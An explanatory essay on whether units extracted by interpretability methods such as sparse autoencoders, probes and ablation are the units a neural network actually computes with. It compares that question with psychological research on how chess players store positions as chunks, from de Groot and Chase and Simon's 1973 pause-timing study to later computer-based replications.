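# Whether extracted interpretability units are the units a network actually computes with

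## What it means to say a network computes with a unit

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are good. Nobody writes down the steps a trained network carries out, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work them out by examining the network's internals. Most of their methods begin by dividing the network's activity or weights into parts and giving them names such as "the French-text direction" or "the refusal feature". Each part that a method proposes is a candidate unit. It is also a functional unit if the network uses the part's contents together, in a role that later computation depends on.

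An extraction method returns parts whatever the network is like, just as a grid laid over a photograph divides it into squares whether or not they match the objects in the picture. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test rather than settling it before the research starts.

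### Activations, tokens and neurons

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for each token position. That list is an activation. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, a layer adds its results to the list it receives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update, in essence, as

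new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's activation, a list of numbers, by weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, and multiplies by weights again. An activation with 1,000 entries is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions across the entries.

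A neuron, here, is a single entry in such a list. Researchers at first hoped that neurons would serve as units, but this mostly failed because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons are called polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

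The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts must share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes each concept as having its own direction, with the directions nearly at right angles. Because the angles are not exact, concepts interfere, and the presence of one makes others look slightly present too. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the conditions as a chain of inequalities, in which the number of concepts active on any one input is far smaller than the number of neurons, which is far smaller than the total number of concepts.

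*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how three concepts can share two neurons. The activation has two entries, one for each neuron, and the concepts have directions 120 degrees apart. If one concept is present with strength 1, measuring along its own direction gives 1 and measuring along either of the others gives −0.5. Setting negative numbers to zero then recovers the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. If all three concepts are present at equal strength, however, they cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when none is present. The scheme works because most concepts are absent most of the time. Each neuron responds to at least two of the three concepts, so neither makes a good unit.

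Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even in networks with enough neurons to represent each feature separately. Shi and colleagues describe a more mundane cause. If two concepts are stored at right angles and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, every neuron responds to both concepts even though the directions do not overlap. Whatever the cause, it makes sense to study directions as well as single neurons. Single neurons can still be informative, since Hu and colleagues cite work that found individual neurons with a clear meaning and changed a network's behaviour by manipulating them.

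### The sparse autoencoder

The best-known tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature, which has a direction and, on each input, a strength. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, set out the two steps. An encoder turns the activation x into a list of strengths f:

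f = σ(Wx + b)

Here W and b are learned, and σ is a function that never gives a negative number and leaves most strengths at zero. A decoder then multiplies each feature's direction d by its strength and adds up the results, together with a learned constant c:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c

Training adjusts all of these quantities to make a loss small, on average, over activations from a large body of text. In its standard form the loss is

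loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation. The second term penalises the strengths, with a weight λ that the researcher chooses. Researchers usually fix each direction's length at 1. Barez and colleagues explain that without this rule, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and stretching the directions to compensate, without making anything sparser.

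Suppose the activation is x = (3, 10, 9), the constant is zero, and the encoder activates two features. Feature A has direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and strength 5, so it contributes (3, 4, 0). Feature B has direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) and strength 10, so it contributes (0, 6, 8). The rebuilt activation is (3, 10, 8), which is 1 too low in the last coordinate. The squared error is 1 and the strengths add up to 15, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5.

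Suppose the dictionary also contains a feature C with direction (0, 0, 1). Switching C on at strength 1 makes the reconstruction exact and lowers the loss to 1.6. With λ = 2, however, switching C on raises the loss from 31 to 32. The researcher's choice of λ therefore determines whether this activation is split into two parts or three, even though the network is the same in both cases. The loss also doesn't take into account what later layers do with the activation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the evidence from a trained autoencoder as modest because it shows that a sparse set of directions reconstructs the activations well but leaves open whether it is the only such set.

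### Changing a unit: ablation, patching and steering

To find out whether a network depends on a candidate unit, researchers change the unit while the network runs and compare the outputs. Ablation removes the unit by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. In the example above, setting feature A to zero subtracts (3, 4, 0) from the original activation, so the later layers receive (0, 6, 9).

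Patching replaces part of a network's activity on one input with activity recorded on another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activity of one component, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activity in place of that component's own. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

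Steering adds or amplifies a direction in the activations to change the output. Adding 5 times feature A's direction to (3, 10, 9) gives (6, 14, 9), and the researcher checks whether the output moves towards what feature A supposedly represents. Steering is weaker evidence than ablation about whether ordinary behaviour depends on the unit, because it can push an activation to values that no ordinary input produces.

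### Three claims that are easy to run together

When someone announces that a network "has a unit for" something, the announcement could mean any of these:

- **Readability:** information can be read from the unit.
- **Influence:** changing the unit changes the output.
- **Unity:** the network treats the unit as one thing with one role.

Of the three claims, only the unity claim means that the candidate is a functional unit. The other two resemble criteria in philosophy. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criteria, which require that a pattern of activity carry information about a property and that the system use this information for its task. Shi and colleagues use a finer scale with six levels, from a concept leaving some statistical trace in the activations to an explanation that predicts the results of experiments it was not fitted to. But a network can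 use the information a pattern carries even if the pattern's boundaries don't match those of a functional unit.

Researchers usually test readability with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from activations. A probe can succeed on activations that have no influence on the network's output. For example, a network that rates film reviews might have a layer whose activations have three entries. The last step adds the first two entries to get the rating and multiplies the third by zero. The third entry happens to be 1 for reviews in French and 0 for all others. A probe on that entry identifies the language every time, but ablating the entry changes no ratings.

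Real networks can contain information that a probe can read but that seems not to affect their output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers, which process images as sequences of tokens, on a counting task. In the final layer, probes could accurately read the count from the tokens covering the objects, but patching those tokens no longer affected the prediction. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked only at trials where a language model had answered incorrectly. In one setting, a probe on the last layer still identified the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance. This evidence is less direct because a probe changes nothing in the model, but it also suggests that a network doesn't use everything that can be read from it.

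A poor probe score is not conclusive either. In the same counting study, patching object tokens in the middle layers flipped predictions even though probes recovered little about the count there. Shi and colleagues give a simple example in which a single number encodes two rare concepts, with +1 for one and −1 for the other. A linear probe can account for at most half the variation in either concept, while a nonlinear readout accounts for almost all of it.

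The difference between influencing the output and being a single unit gets less attention. Imagine that an extraction method, run on news reports, proposes two neurons as one unit because they are usually active in the same sentences. One neuron raises the probability of a closing quotation mark, and the other raises the probability of the word "said". Ablating the pair changes the output, so the candidate meets the influence criterion. But suppose that removing the quotation neuron lowers the probability of a quotation mark from 60 to 20 per cent whether or not the other neuron is active, and that later layers never combine the two. Then the method has grouped two separate parts of the network because journalists often use quotation marks and "said" together.

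Makelov and colleagues showed that an effect on the output can also mislead, because patching along a direction can activate a dormant pathway that the network does not normally use for the task. For example, suppose a layer's activation is (1, 0) on one input and (−1, 0) on another, and later layers ignore the first entry and respond only to the second. The second entry is zero on both inputs, so this layer does not normally help the network tell them apart. Patching from the first input into the second along the diagonal direction (1, 1) changes the activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second entry now has a value that neither input produced, and the output changes. The two inputs differ along the diagonal only because of the first entry, but the patch affects the output only through the second. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a real language model on a task about which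 of two names should complete a sentence. The direction was in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing.

The effect of an intervention also reflects how the rest of the system reacts, which makes both positive and negative results harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, in which briefly silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to that region. Similarly, later components of a language model can partly compensate for an ablated one. Joshi and colleagues explain what a researcher can conclude about refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If changing an activation changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can claim that effect under the conditions tested, but cannot yet claim that the activation is the refusal mechanism.

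### Cohesion, separation and reuse

If the network does treat a candidate as one thing with one role, some further observations should follow.

**Cohesion** means that the parts inside the unit work together. Removing one part should disrupt what the others contribute, so that the effect of removing them all differs from the sum of the effects of removing each alone. The invented pair of neurons lacks cohesion, because each neuron contributes the same amount whether or not the other is present. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) made an early attempt to measure cohesion by comparing clusters of neurons with random groups. The clusters scored higher on importance (how far accuracy falls when the cluster is removed) and on coherence. The coherence score came from feature visualisation, which constructs inputs that strongly activate chosen neurons, so it is better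 evidence of what the neurons respond to than of whether later layers use them together.

**Separation** means that this dependence drops at the unit's edges. Adding a neighbouring neuron to the unit, or removing one from it, should make the unit measurably worse. One could look for edges in the wiring. *Neuronal Group Communication for Efficient Neural representation* (2025), for example, defines a group of neurons by dense connections inside and sparse connections outside. The paper also notes that neuroscientists distinguish physical wiring from functional connection. The unity claim is about functional connection. Where units follow one another in time or along a text, separation should also produce a boundary effect, a measurable change in behaviour or processing where one unit ends and the next begins.

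**Reuse** means that the same unit plays the same role across different inputs. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) trained networks on a task that required the same addition twice, with separate inputs and outputs each time. Typical networks developed specialised parts but tended not to use one part for both additions. A candidate that fails on reuse might therefore still be a real unit with a narrow role. Failing on cohesion is more damaging because it removes the reason for counting the parts as one unit.

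Psychologists who studied chess faced the same problem. They proposed that strong players remember a position as a small number of chess chunks, groups of pieces that a player stores and recalls as one item. An observer can group the pieces by colour, by distance or by which pieces defend each other, and many of these groups will look sensible to another chess player, but the player's memory may not contain them. A group that made sense to the psychologist might have been two items in the player's memory, or part of a larger one. The psychologists could not inspect or ablate the stored items, so they looked for the edges of chunks in which pieces a player put back on the board together and where the player paused.

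## The 1973 experiment that measured chess chunks

Psychologists knew that chess masters remember positions unusually well before anyone tried to measure chunks. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud as they studied a position. Masters and weaker players did not differ much in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. He suspected that the masters' advantage arose in the first seconds of looking at the board, and in 1944 he ran a memory experiment to test this.

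*Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978) reports a memory test of four players: the former world champion Max Euwe, de Groot himself (a weak master, by his own account), a former champion of Utrecht, and a weaker player. Each saw positions from little-known master games for 2 to 15 seconds and then reproduced them from memory. Over 14 positions they scored 93, 93, 68 and 51 per cent of the possible points, although the two weaker players had slightly longer to look at some positions. Euwe reproduced one position with 22 pieces perfectly after seeing it for 5 seconds. When asked whether he had perceived the pieces one by one, he answered "Always in complexes", and gave the cramped area around the black king as an example.

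De Groot concluded that a master perceives a position as a few large groups, each familiar from experience. Much of his evidence came from players' descriptions of their own perception, and it did not show where one group ended and the next began. The limits of short-term memory also suggested grouping. If a master can hold about five items at once and recalls more than 20 pieces, each item must contain at least four pieces on average. But an average size doesn't show which pieces belong together. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) therefore looked for the boundaries of the groups.

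### Three players and two tasks

Chase and Simon tested a master, a Class A player (two rating classes below master) and a beginner. Twenty positions came from published games between strong players. Ten were middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, and ten were endgames with 12 to 15. Chase and Simon made eight more positions by rearranging the pieces from real positions at random.

In the copying task, a board on the player's left held a position, and he rebuilt it on an empty board in front of him, looking across as often as he liked. In the recall task, he saw the position for 5 seconds before a partition hid it, then rebuilt what he could from memory. If he made mistakes, he cleared the board and tried again after another 5-second look, though the main results come from first attempts. In each task, every player worked through five middle-game positions, five endgame positions and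 four random ones. Chase and Simon filmed the players and timed the gap between placing one piece and the next to a tenth of a second.

### Recall of real and random positions

After one look at a middle-game position, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the Class A player about 8 and the beginner about 4. In endgames the figures were about 8, 7 and 4. On the random boards the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, estimated from the original graph that on random boards the master placed about 2 pieces correctly, the Class A player about 2.5 and the beginner about 3.

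The master's sixteen pieces fell well short of the 23 or 24 out of 25 that de Groot's best players typically recalled. Chase and Simon suspected that their choice of positions was the reason, since some came from games by weaker players or from the middle of an exchange of pieces. On nine new positions from a book of chess puzzles, the master's score rose from 62 to 81 per cent, and the other two players also improved. He recognised four of the nine positions within a second, but he recalled those hardly better than the rest (83 against 79 per cent), so he was not simply remembering famous games.

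The random boards controlled for general memory, since they contained the same pieces in a different arrangement. The results show that the master's advantage depended on the arrangement, but not how he divided it up. His advantage disappeared completely on the random boards, but in the 12 other experiments with random positions that Gobet and Simon compared, the strongest group recalled more than the weakest. That advantage is usually small, at about one extra piece for every 400 rating points, compared with about five on real positions. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) extended the finding beyond chess with a meta-analysis. A small advantage is compatible with chunks, because a player who knows many patterns will occasionally find one on a random board by chance.

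### Pauses as boundaries

To divide the copying task into chunks, Chase and Simon assumed that a player takes in one chunk per glance, so the pieces he places before looking back form one chunk. This wasn't guaranteed, but the players said they found it more comfortable to look often than to hold a lot in mind. Hardly any of the master's glances lasted more than 4 seconds, even including the time to turn his head and place the next piece.

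The gap between pieces placed after a single glance rarely exceeded 2 seconds. When a player looked back between pieces, the gap averaged 2.8 seconds for the master, 3.2 for the Class A player and 3.5 for the beginner. The recall task had no glances between pieces, but its gaps followed a similar distribution, with many short ones and a tail of long ones. Chase and Simon therefore assigned two successively recalled pieces to the same chunk if the gap between them was less than 2 seconds, and started a new chunk if it was longer.

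Suppose a player puts back a king, a rook and two pawns with gaps of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 seconds, waits 3.5 seconds, and then places a knight and a bishop 1.2 seconds apart. The rule gives one chunk of four pieces and another of two.

The rule had some theory behind it. Chase and Simon proposed that short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, while long-term memory holds the contents. A player needs about 2 seconds to start on a new chunk, then a few tenths of a second for each further piece. An earlier study of mental arithmetic had produced similar times. The exact cut-off mattered little, since 2.5 seconds would have given essentially the same results.

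Still, the groups were only candidate units at this point, because any cut-off would have divided the sequence into groups, much as a sparse autoencoder divides an activation into features at any value of λ. A player might pause because he has finished a chunk, or because he is looking for a bishop among the spare pieces.

### Checking the boundaries against chess relations

The study gets its force from a second measurement, which played no part in setting the boundaries. For every two pieces that a player placed in succession, Chase and Simon recorded which of five relations held between them:

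- **Attack:** one piece attacks the other.
- **Defence:** one piece defends the other.
- **Proximity:** the pieces stand on adjacent squares, including diagonally.
- **Colour:** both pieces are the same colour.
- **Type:** both are pawns, both are rooks, and so on.

To work out how often each combination would occur by chance, they listed every possible pair of pieces in the positions. (A board with 25 pieces has 300 pairs.) If the pauses had fallen at arbitrary points, pieces placed just before and just after a long pause would have been related in much the same ways as pieces placed in quick succession. The table gives 5 of the 16 possible combinations, as percentages of pairs in real positions.

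| Relations between the two pieces | Chance | Same glance | Short pause | Across glances | Long pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 20.3 | 25.8 |
| Colour only | 25.5 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 28.3 | 22.4 |
| Defence, proximity, colour | 4.7 | 15.0 | 19.8 | 11.3 | 19.0 |
| Proximity, colour, type | 1.1 | 16.4 | 21.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Defence, proximity, colour, type | 1.6 | 23.0 | 17.9 | 0.9 | 2.6 |

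Unrelated pieces make up almost a third of all possible pairs, but players rarely placed two unrelated pieces in succession within a chunk. The bottom row consists almost entirely of pawn chains, which are diagonal lines of pawns that defend one another. They account for less than 2 per cent of possible pairs but around 20 per cent of the pairs within chunks.

Over all 16 combinations, the percentages within a glance correlate at .89 with those for short pauses, so two ways of segmenting two different tasks picked out the same kinds of pair. The percentages across glances and across long pauses correlate at .91, but this is weaker evidence because both also correlate with the chance percentages, at .81 and .87, and any two sets of numbers that resemble chance will also resemble each other. The percentages within a glance and for short pauses have about zero correlation with chance.

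The exception in the table is adjacent pieces of the same colour but different types, with one defending the other. These pairs came up almost as often after a long pause as after a short one, and far more often than expected by chance. Chase and Simon suggest that pieces already placed on the board reminded players of their neighbours. If they are right, a completed chunk can still influence what the player recalls next.

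A more awkward possibility is that the link between relations and pauses comes from how players handled the pieces. The very shortest pauses came almost entirely from players who picked up several pawns or both rooks at once, which would make pieces of the same type follow each other quickly whether or not the player had stored them together. Chase and Simon answered that the results did not change when they repeated the experiment with players naming the pieces aloud or writing them on a diagram. *Expert Chess Memory* (Gobet and Simon, 1998) later used a procedure that removed the handling of pieces, and its data on pauses and relations correlated highly with the originals.

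Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015) defined chunks without using timing in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*. They counted pieces as a chunk if a person recalled them together, with no others in between, on two separate attempts at the same position. Successive pieces within these chunks shared 2.74 relations on average, compared with 1.18 for successive pieces from different chunks. So the difference in relations does not depend on the 2-second rule.

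The number of relations between successive pieces in a chunk doesn't depend on knowing how to play chess either. Gong and colleagues compared 25 rated players with 25 people who could not correctly describe how a knight or a pawn moves. Within chunks, successive pieces shared an average of 2.81 relations for the players and 2.66 for the non-players, which is not a significant difference. The players did average more attack and defence relations, with 0.47 compared to 0.23 for the non-players.

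In the 1973 data, the pattern of relations between recalled pieces was nearly the same for the master, the Class A player and the beginner, with correlations between .91 and .95. Linhares and Freitas argued that these relations cannot be evidence of stored chunks if people without such chunks produce the same pattern. Lane and Gobet (2011), in *Perception in chess and beyond*, replied that the essential comparison is between pairs of pieces within a chunk and pairs across a boundary, and that players at every level build chunks from the same perceptual features. This reply addresses the doubt about whether the boundaries are real, but it gives less support to the claim that the chunks consist of chess knowledge, since a row of white pawns looks like a group to anyone.

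Chase and Simon also examined what the master's chunks contained. Of his 77 chunks with at least two pieces, 60 were pawn chains, castled-king positions (a king tucked behind pawns near a corner) or clusters of pieces of the same colour. In 11 of the 18 attacks they judged strongest in the positions, the master had put at least two of the attacking pieces in the same chunk. This would be evidence of chess knowledge, because such pieces often stand far apart. But Chase and Simon got the idea from the same records they tested it on, and they do not report how often this would happen by chance.

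### What the errors add

If players store groups of pieces as single items, their mistakes should reflect this. Chase and Simon observed that players first put down the pieces they knew, in quick bursts. Errors usually came later, after long pauses, and between pieces with few relations.

The late, slow guesses are weak evidence compared with the pauses and relations. Chase and Simon mention them only briefly and give no counts. A player who had stored every piece separately would also guess late and slowly, because someone who has run out of memories has to stop and think. More usefully, the results stayed the same when Chase and Simon scored only correctly placed pieces, so errors did not create the pattern of relations.

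Errors are better evidence when people recall or lose certain pieces together. A player who has stored four pieces as one item should tend to get all four right or all four wrong. Gobet and Simon describe a later study by Gold and Opwis, who grouped pieces by how often players got both members of a pair right or both wrong. The resulting groups, such as castled positions and pawn chains, resembled those that researchers had found from pauses. But Gold and Opwis pooled the players' results, so a group might reflect which parts of a position most people find easy rather than what any one person stored.

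The content of a mistake can also be informative. In one of his own trials, de Groot was the subject, and the experimenter had set up a black pawn where a bishop belonged. De Groot tried to work out where the missing bishop had been. He ruled out one square because a bishop there would have attacked his pawn, and doubted another because it would have stopped Black from castling. He remembered these possibilities better than he remembered whether there was a bishop at all. Linhares, Freitas and colleagues (2012) used errors as their main evidence in *Entanglement of perception and reasoning in the combinatorial game of chess*. They analysed 25 types of error in a new reconstruction experiment and questioned the 1973 account of what chunks contain.

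De Groot's search for the bishop also shows why counting chunks is difficult, because a strong player can put pieces on the right squares by reasoning. Chase and Simon cite his estimate that a player could get more than 44 per cent of a position right just by setting up a typical master position. They tried to exclude such reconstruction from their count by treating recall as over when a player paused for 10 seconds or more and then made mostly errors, or when he made errors amid a series of pauses of at least 5 seconds.

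### The prediction that failed

Chase and Simon expected short-term memory to hold the same number of items in everyone. The master should therefore have recalled larger chunks than the other players, but not more chunks.

The master's chunks were larger than the other players' in the recall task. In middle games they averaged 2.5 pieces, against 2.1 for the Class A player and 1.9 for the beginner. The difference was clearest in the first chunk each player put down (3.8, 2.6 and 2.4 pieces). In the copying task, however, the master averaged 2.0 pieces per glance, the same as the beginner and fewer than the Class A player's 2.8.

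The number of chunks recalled rose with skill. In middle games the master averaged 7.7, the Class A player 5.7 and the beginner 5.3. In endgames the averages were 7.6, 6.4 and 4.2. All of these numbers are small enough for short-term memory, but the theory had not predicted that better players would recall more chunks. In middle games the master recalled 45 per cent more chunks than the beginner, and his chunks were 32 per cent larger on average. By this measure, the extra chunks contributed at least as much to his advantage as the larger chunk size did.

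Chase and Simon offer two explanations. The master may have organised several chunks into a larger structure, so that short-term memory held fewer items than the pauses suggested. Or he may have reconstructed some pieces from general knowledge. Their rule for excluding reconstructed pieces relied on errors, so it was less likely to catch a master's guesses, which are more often right. Under either explanation, the chunks identified from the videotape don't match the items in short-term memory one to one, because the pauses split larger units or because some chunks were never in short-term memory. Later experiments revised both the size and the number of chunks.

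### One master and no intervention

The study's findings about a master's chunks all come from one man. Gobet and Simon note that he was playing little chess at the time and recalled less than other masters in similar tests. They add that the number of pieces a hand can hold may have limited the size of the chunks.

The pause method also assumes that a player recalls each chunk in a single burst and that chunks do not overlap. Gobet and Simon report that when the psychologist Michelene Chi asked players to draw boundaries around the groups they saw, some groups overlapped. The players still took about 3 seconds to place a piece across a boundary and about 1.5 seconds to place one within it, which supports the timing rule despite the overlap.

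A more serious limit for the question of functional units is that Chase and Simon only observed players, so they could not test cohesion directly by deleting one piece from a stored chunk. Later experiments came closer to an intervention by changing what players saw or heard. Charness presented the pieces of a position one at a time, while Frey and Adesman showed them in groups, usually of four. In both studies, players recalled more when the pieces came chunk by chunk than when they came column by column. In Frey and Adesman's experiment, players even recalled more after seeing six groups for 2 seconds each than after seeing the whole position for 12 seconds. These groups evidently help people store a position, but they could do so even if a player looking at the whole board would have divided it differently.

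## How later studies revised the size and number of chess chunks

The largest chunk that Chase and Simon's master recalled had seven pieces. When Gobet and Simon repeated the experiment on a computer for *Expert Chess Memory*, the largest chunk that masters recalled from a real position averaged about 17 pieces, and a few reconstructions consisted of a single chunk. The new experiment supported the claim that players store groups of pieces but changed the estimates of how big the groups are and how many a player holds at once.

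### A screen in place of a board

Gobet and Simon tested 26 players: five masters, nine players from the class below and twelve Class A players. To place a piece, a player clicked on its type in a box beside the board and then on a square, so nobody could pick up several pieces together. When copying, players clicked to switch between the original position and their own version. Placing a piece with a mouse is slower than placing one by hand, so Gobet and Simon subtracted the time each player took to move the cursor to the square.

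After this correction, 79.5 per cent of placements within a glance took less than 2 seconds, compared with 1.1 per cent of those that followed another look at the original. The 2-second rule therefore separated the two kinds of placement at least as well as it had in 1973.

In the recall task, Gobet and Simon counted the chess relations between successively placed pieces for pauses of different lengths. Below 1.8 seconds, pairs with three or four relations outnumbered pairs with one or none. Above 2.2 seconds, pairs with one or none were more common, and between those values the numbers were almost equal. A gradual decline in relations would also produce a crossover somewhere, but this one came almost exactly at 2 seconds, the cutoff Chase and Simon had chosen without using the relations.

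The agreement is weaker for individual placements. Gobet and Simon classified every pair twice, once by the pause and once by whether the pieces shared at least two relations. The two methods agreed on 64 to 74 per cent of placements, depending on the task and the type of position, which is far more than expected by chance. But they disagreed on at least a quarter of placements about whether the piece belonged to the same chunk as the one before it. The data are therefore stronger evidence that chunks exist than of where any particular chunk begins and ends.

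Gobet and Simon also considered whether chunks might be a by-product of slowing recall. People generally take longer over each item as recall goes on, so a timing rule could lump the early pieces together and split the later ones even if memory contained no groups. To check, they defined chunks by shared relations instead of pauses. Over 30 pieces, pauses within chunks grew by about half, while pauses between chunks doubled. If slowing alone explained the chunks, both should have grown at a similar rate.

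Chase and Simon had originally expected masters' advantage to come mostly from larger chunks, but in 1973 the number of chunks also rose with skill. With the larger chunks found on the screen, most of that difference in number disappeared. Masters recalled at most about one chunk more than Class A players, so most of their advantage did come from chunk size.

### The same players on both displays

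The difference between the two studies could have come from the players, since the 1973 master was in his forties and out of practice. Gobet and Clarkson (2004), in *Chunks in expert memory*, therefore tested the same 12 people on a screen and on a physical board. Four were masters, four were Class B players and four were unrated novices. The table gives the masters' results, with the largest chunk measured in pieces.

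| Masters' results | Screen | Physical board |
|---|---|---|
| Largest chunk, recalling real positions | 14.8 | 7.5 |
| Largest chunk, copying real positions | 12.9 | 3.8 |
| Largest chunk, recalling random positions | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Number of chunks, recalling real positions | under 3 | 4.5 |

The display did not significantly affect how many pieces people recalled correctly, but the same timing rule divided the masters' recall into fewer, larger chunks on the screen.

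Gobet and Clarkson's explanation is that a hand holds only four or five chess pieces. Suppose a master has stored 12 pieces as one chunk. On a physical board he might put down five, reach for five more, and then reach for the last two. If each reach takes more than 2 seconds, the rule records chunks of five, five and two. The apparatus would then partly determine the measured chunk size, much as a sparse autoencoder's dictionary size can affect how finely it divides a concept.

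The results for random positions partly support this explanation. Such positions contain few large chunks to break up, and the number of chunks recalled on the physical board stayed between 1.3 and 2.1. But Gobet and Clarkson had predicted that no chunk on the physical board would exceed four or five pieces, and the masters' largest averaged 7.5, so players must sometimes have fetched more pieces without a long pause. The masters' largest chunk in random positions also doubled, from 3.3 pieces on the physical board to 6.7 on the screen, even though a hand can hold more than three pieces. Hand size probably explains some but not all of the difference between the displays. A more direct test would have players pick up only one piece at a time on a physical board.

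Using a screen and mouse could have made chunks look too large. A player might retrieve the next chunk while still placing a piece with the mouse, so that two small chunks are recorded as one. Gobet and Simon replied that this would even out the pauses and destroy the chunks. That is not very reassuring, because a timing rule counts a long series of short, even pauses as one big chunk. Their better reply was that it is unclear why this should affect masters more than Class A players, though masters might retrieve the next chunk faster.

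In the copying task, players may also have built new chunks during the experiment, because they studied the original for much longer on the screen than on the board. The median gap between placements with a look in between was 8.2 seconds on the screen and 2.2 seconds on the board. Gobet and Clarkson therefore looked separately at chunks that players copied after viewing the position for less than 3 seconds. Among these, 67 per cent of the masters' chunks contained at least four pieces, compared with 41 per cent for Class B players and 12 per cent for novices. Chunk size did not increase with viewing time for these short looks, but when players looked for more than 3 seconds, the two correlated at between .52 and .71. So the copying task probably overestimates chunk size, but masters also took in sizeable groups too quickly to have assembled them during the task.

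The physical board can also hide boundaries between chunks. On it, 95 per cent of placements within a glance took less than 2 seconds, but so did 42.6 per cent of placements between glances. Gobet and Clarkson suggest that players looked back at the original while carrying a piece to its square, which added little time. Players could not do this on the screen, where no placement between glances took less than 2.5 seconds. A timing rule on a physical board may therefore split a chunk when the player's hand is empty, and join two chunks when the player looks and moves a piece at the same time.

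### Groups that players drew themselves

Another way to find chunks is a partitioning task, in which players receive a printed position and circle the pieces that belong together. In Chi's 1978 study, the boundaries players drew matched their pauses. Gobet and Clarkson added a partitioning task at the end of their experiment, expecting the circled groups to resemble the chunks they had identified from pauses.

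They compared the circled groups with chunks from the copying task and counted a group as a match if all of its pieces, or all but one, fell inside a group of the other kind. By this measure, 79 per cent of the circled groups matched a chunk, but only 35 per cent of chunks matched a circled group. In real positions, chunks averaged 9.8 pieces and circled groups 3.9, so a circled group could fit inside a chunk much more easily than the reverse. If a player circles four pieces that all belong to a chunk of ten, the circled group counts as a match but the chunk does not.

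For the same reason, the 79 per cent is weak evidence that the two methods agree. If the timing rule had put every piece on the board into one chunk, every circled group would have matched it. In random positions, where players should have had far fewer familiar groups, the figure rose to 87 per cent.

The players may not have taken the task very seriously. They had 28 positions to partition at the end of a long session, and many were losing interest. The instructions also didn't define a meaningful group. One novice usually circled a few small groups, but in two positions separated the white pieces from the black. The mismatch might therefore reflect a poor partitioning task as much as a poor timing rule.

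An earlier study by Freyhoff, Gruber and Ziegler suggests that both methods may identify real groups at different scales. They asked players to divide a position into groups, then to split these into smaller groups and combine them into larger ones. Masters made larger groups than Class B players at all three levels. The masters' initial groups averaged 3.6 pieces, much closer to the size of the 1973 chunks than to that of the largest ones on the screen. If memory for a position is organised in levels, the size of a chunk depends on which level the experimenter measures.

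Overlapping groups, like some in Chi's study, are harder to handle. If a rook belongs both to a castled king's defences and to a group of pieces attacking along a file, a timing rule must assign it to only one group, depending on when the player puts it down.

The problem is more obvious in Go, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. In *Skilled perception in Go* (1976), Reitman tried the timing method on a Go master and a beginner, but no single cut-off gave consistent and accurate chunks for either player. *Memory Performance of Master Go Players*, by Burmeister, Saito and colleagues, reports that Reitman concluded that Go chunks form overlapping clusters rather than a simple sequence or groups within groups. Reitman's study tested only two players, so it can't establish how Go players in general remember positions, but it shows that a cut-off that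 works for one kind of material may fail on another.

### Memory that survives an interruption

Chunking theory, as Chase and Simon proposed it, also had trouble explaining experiments on interference. In the theory, a player who has just seen a position holds labels for about seven familiar chunks in short-term memory. Storing a new chunk in long-term memory takes about 8 seconds, so a 5-second look is too short to form a lasting record of which chunks were on the board. Another task that occupies short-term memory should therefore make the player forget most of the position.

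Charness, and separately Frey and Adesman, tested this in 1976 by giving players other tasks between seeing a position and rebuilding it. The interruptions had little effect on recall. Simon and Gobet's *Expertise Effects in Memory Recall* (2000) calls this an even more serious gap in the theory than the 1973 result on the number of chunks. Gobet's *Expert Memory* (1998), which compares four theories of chess memory, also lists it among the findings that are hard to explain with chunking theory.

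To repair the theory, Simon had suggested in 1976 that a player might need only a second or two to add a chunk to a structure already in long-term memory, even though building the structure takes much longer. Research on memory for digits supported this idea. After about two years of almost daily practice, two people learned to memorise lists of 80 or more digits, presented at one per second. Chase and his colleagues concluded that the two had built structures in long-term memory with empty slots, each of which they could fill within a second.

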